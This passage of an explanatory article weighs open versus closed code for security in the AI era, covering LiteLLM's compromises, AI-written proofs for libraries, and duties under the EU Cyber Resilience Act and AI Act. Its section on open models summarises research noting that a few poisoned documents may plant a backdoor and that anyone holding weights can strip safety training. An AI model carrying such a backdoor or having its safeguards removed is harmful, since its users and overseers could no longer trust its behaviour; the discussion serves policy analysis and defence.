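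FOSS Force replies that AI can read compiled programs too. It cites Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux company CIQ, who described giving a model the raw machine code of an Apple II program printed in 1986. The model reconstructed how the program worked and found a subtle bug. That program is tiny compared with a modern product, but models are improving quickly, so size offers less protection every year.

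The reply is strongest for closed software that customers install, such as NVIDIA's libraries, because attackers can get a copy. It is weaker for a hosted service such as Cal.com, where attackers never receive the program that runs on the servers and can only send it requests and study the parts that run in a browser. Hiding the source probably slows them down, but the flaws remain, and outsiders who might have reported them can no longer read the code.

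Outsiders can help find flaws in shared code. After the March attack, BerriAI paid for an audit and offered rewards for reported flaws. Researchers have since reported several, including one in the code that checks API keys and another that could let strangers bypass the login under certain conditions, according to LiteLLM's security notices (2026). A closed company can also pay auditors and run AI scanners, but it has to choose who sees the code. LiteLLM's flaws had already reached users when researchers reported them, so too few people had read the public code carefully before then.

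Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was. AI shortens the time they need to exploit it, but users take as long as before to update. LiteLLM has announced a private registry that will distribute fixes for the most severe flaws before publishing them, and promises that every fix will still become public. This protects the organisations that get fixes early but leaves other users vulnerable for longer. If a fix leaked, those users would be in more danger than if everyone had received it at the same time.

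### Proofs for 123 libraries

AI can also remove flaws before attackers find them. On 22 October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Such a proof covers every input within its stated limits, not just the inputs somebody tried in a test. Engineers have seldom written these proofs because they take so much work. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

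The proofs guarantee only the properties they cover. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't rule out errors on larger inputs, errors that arise when several threads run at once, or a program giving data to the wrong user. Such a proof also wouldn't have stopped the attacks on LiteLLM, because it would have covered the public source code, while the malware was in the packages users downloaded from the registry. Rebuilding releases from the source covered by the proof and comparing them with the published packages would close that gap.

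These proofs are more valuable to outsiders when the code is open, because anyone can check that a proof applies to the code they use. A fix to a shared library also helps every product that contains it. A company with closed code can ask an AI for the same proofs, but its customers have to take the company's word for them. Cal.com's fear may therefore matter most over the next few years, while attackers can scan old code faster than its maintainers can repair or verify it.

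### Why the argument doesn't carry over to models

Supporters of open AI often also apply the many-readers argument to models. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, reviewed the research on this and concluded that the comparison with software fails, even for models whose developers publish the weights, training data and whole training pipeline.

People who use a fully open model still have to trust its developer, for two main reasons. The first is that they can't check where the weights came from. A programmer can cheaply recompile source code and compare the results, but training the same model twice usually gives different weights, and few organisations could afford to repeat a large run. Methods for verifying training have worked on models of about a billion parameters but aren't yet efficient enough for the largest ones. The second reason is that users can't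 read the weights as they would read code to look for a backdoor, and a few poisoned documents in the training data may be enough to plant one.

The other reason is that finding a flaw in a model doesn't lead to a quick repair. A developer can fix a faulty line of code and release a new version, but light retraining may not reliably remove a model's bad behaviour, and anyone with the weights can cheaply strip out its safety training. Attackers can also use the weights, and to some extent the data and pipeline, to design better attacks. Zingg and colleagues expect these conclusions to change as tools improve, and they don't recommend any one level of openness.

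Their comparison supports openness for infrastructure code, with conditions. They say that users of open-source software need little trust in its developer if many people review the code and anyone can rebuild it. In practice, users still have to trust the software's dependencies, build tools and signing system, all of which the LiteLLM attackers used.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

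Somebody has to maintain those parts, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets out who is responsible for them in products sold in the EU. The Act came into force in December 2024. Most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report serious problems since 11 September 2026.

A *manufacturer* is a person or company that develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. From December 2027, manufacturers must assess their products' risks, deliver them without known exploitable flaws, and provide security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. They must also check the third-party components they use, including open-source ones. Fines for breaking the main requirements can be up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

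The Act treats open-source software as commercial only if its manufacturer monetises it, for example by selling it, charging more than cost for support, or using it as a platform for selling other services. Volunteers who earn nothing from the code they publish aren't manufacturers, and neither are people who only contribute to someone else's project.

The Act defines a role between the volunteer and the manufacturer, the *open-source software steward*. This is an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use without being its manufacturer. The PyTorch Foundation appears to be one. A steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that it takes part in development, report flaws that attackers are exploiting. It can't be fined under the Act. On the Act's plain wording, these duties begin in December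 2027, because the article on stewards isn't among those that apply earlier.

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to whoever maintains the component and, if it has written a fix, share the relevant code or documentation. Apache 2.0 lets a startup that adds a secret scheduler to vLLM keep its vLLM fixes private. But once the startup sells a copy to a bank in the EU after December 2027, it must share its security fixes for vLLM's code with the project, though it can keep the scheduler secret. While it sells only API access, its service would mostly fall outside the Act, which covers products and the remote processing they depend on.

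### What the AI Act exempts

The EU's AI Act sets out what people who supply AI owe to those who use it or are affected by it. It mostly exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, do something the Act prohibits, or fall under its transparency rules. High-risk uses include some decisions about hiring, credit and access to public services.

An inference server or model gateway usually isn't an AI system on its own, so the rule on components matters more. A company that supplies components for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers who publish tools under an open-source licence are exempt, except suppliers of general-purpose models. These duties were due to start with the other high-risk rules on 2 August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone those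 rules, to December 2027 for most systems.

Under Recital 103, one of the explanatory notes before the Act's articles, components that their suppliers sell or otherwise monetise don't qualify for the open-source exemptions. Monetising includes charging for technical support and offering services through a related software platform. Putting code in a public repository doesn't count as monetising it, and there is an exception for transactions between very small businesses. Recitals aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

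### An open core under both laws

LiteLLM's paid folder isn't under an open-source licence, and BerriAI sells it. If BerriAI offers it in the EU, the company is therefore a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act and can't use the AI Act's exemption for open-source components.

BerriAI probably has duties for the free core too, though this is harder to decide. Paying customers run the same program, and BerriAI sells support for all of it, which looks like monetisation under both laws. BerriAI could argue that anyone can run the core without paying. A company might have a stronger argument that it has no duties for a library that it publishes separately and never uses to sell anything.

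| Who supplies the code | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act exemption for components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A volunteer with an unpaid fork of LiteLLM | No duties | Yes |
| The PyTorch Foundation, with vLLM | Probably a steward | Probably yes |
| BerriAI, with LiteLLM's free core | Probably a manufacturer | Probably no |
| BerriAI, with the paid folder | Manufacturer | No |
| The startup, selling a modified vLLM to a bank | Manufacturer of the whole product | No |

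If BerriAI is a manufacturer, it now has to report events like the October compromise. The Act counts an incident as severe if it could put malicious code into a product or its users' systems. A manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about a severe incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month after that. The March compromise happened before this duty began.

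Neither law gives the volunteer's users anyone to hold responsible if the fork is insecure. A company that puts the fork in a product is responsible to its own customers for the fork's security, which gives it a reason to pay for the fork's upkeep. A company that only runs the fork internally isn't covered as a manufacturer and has to check the fork itself.
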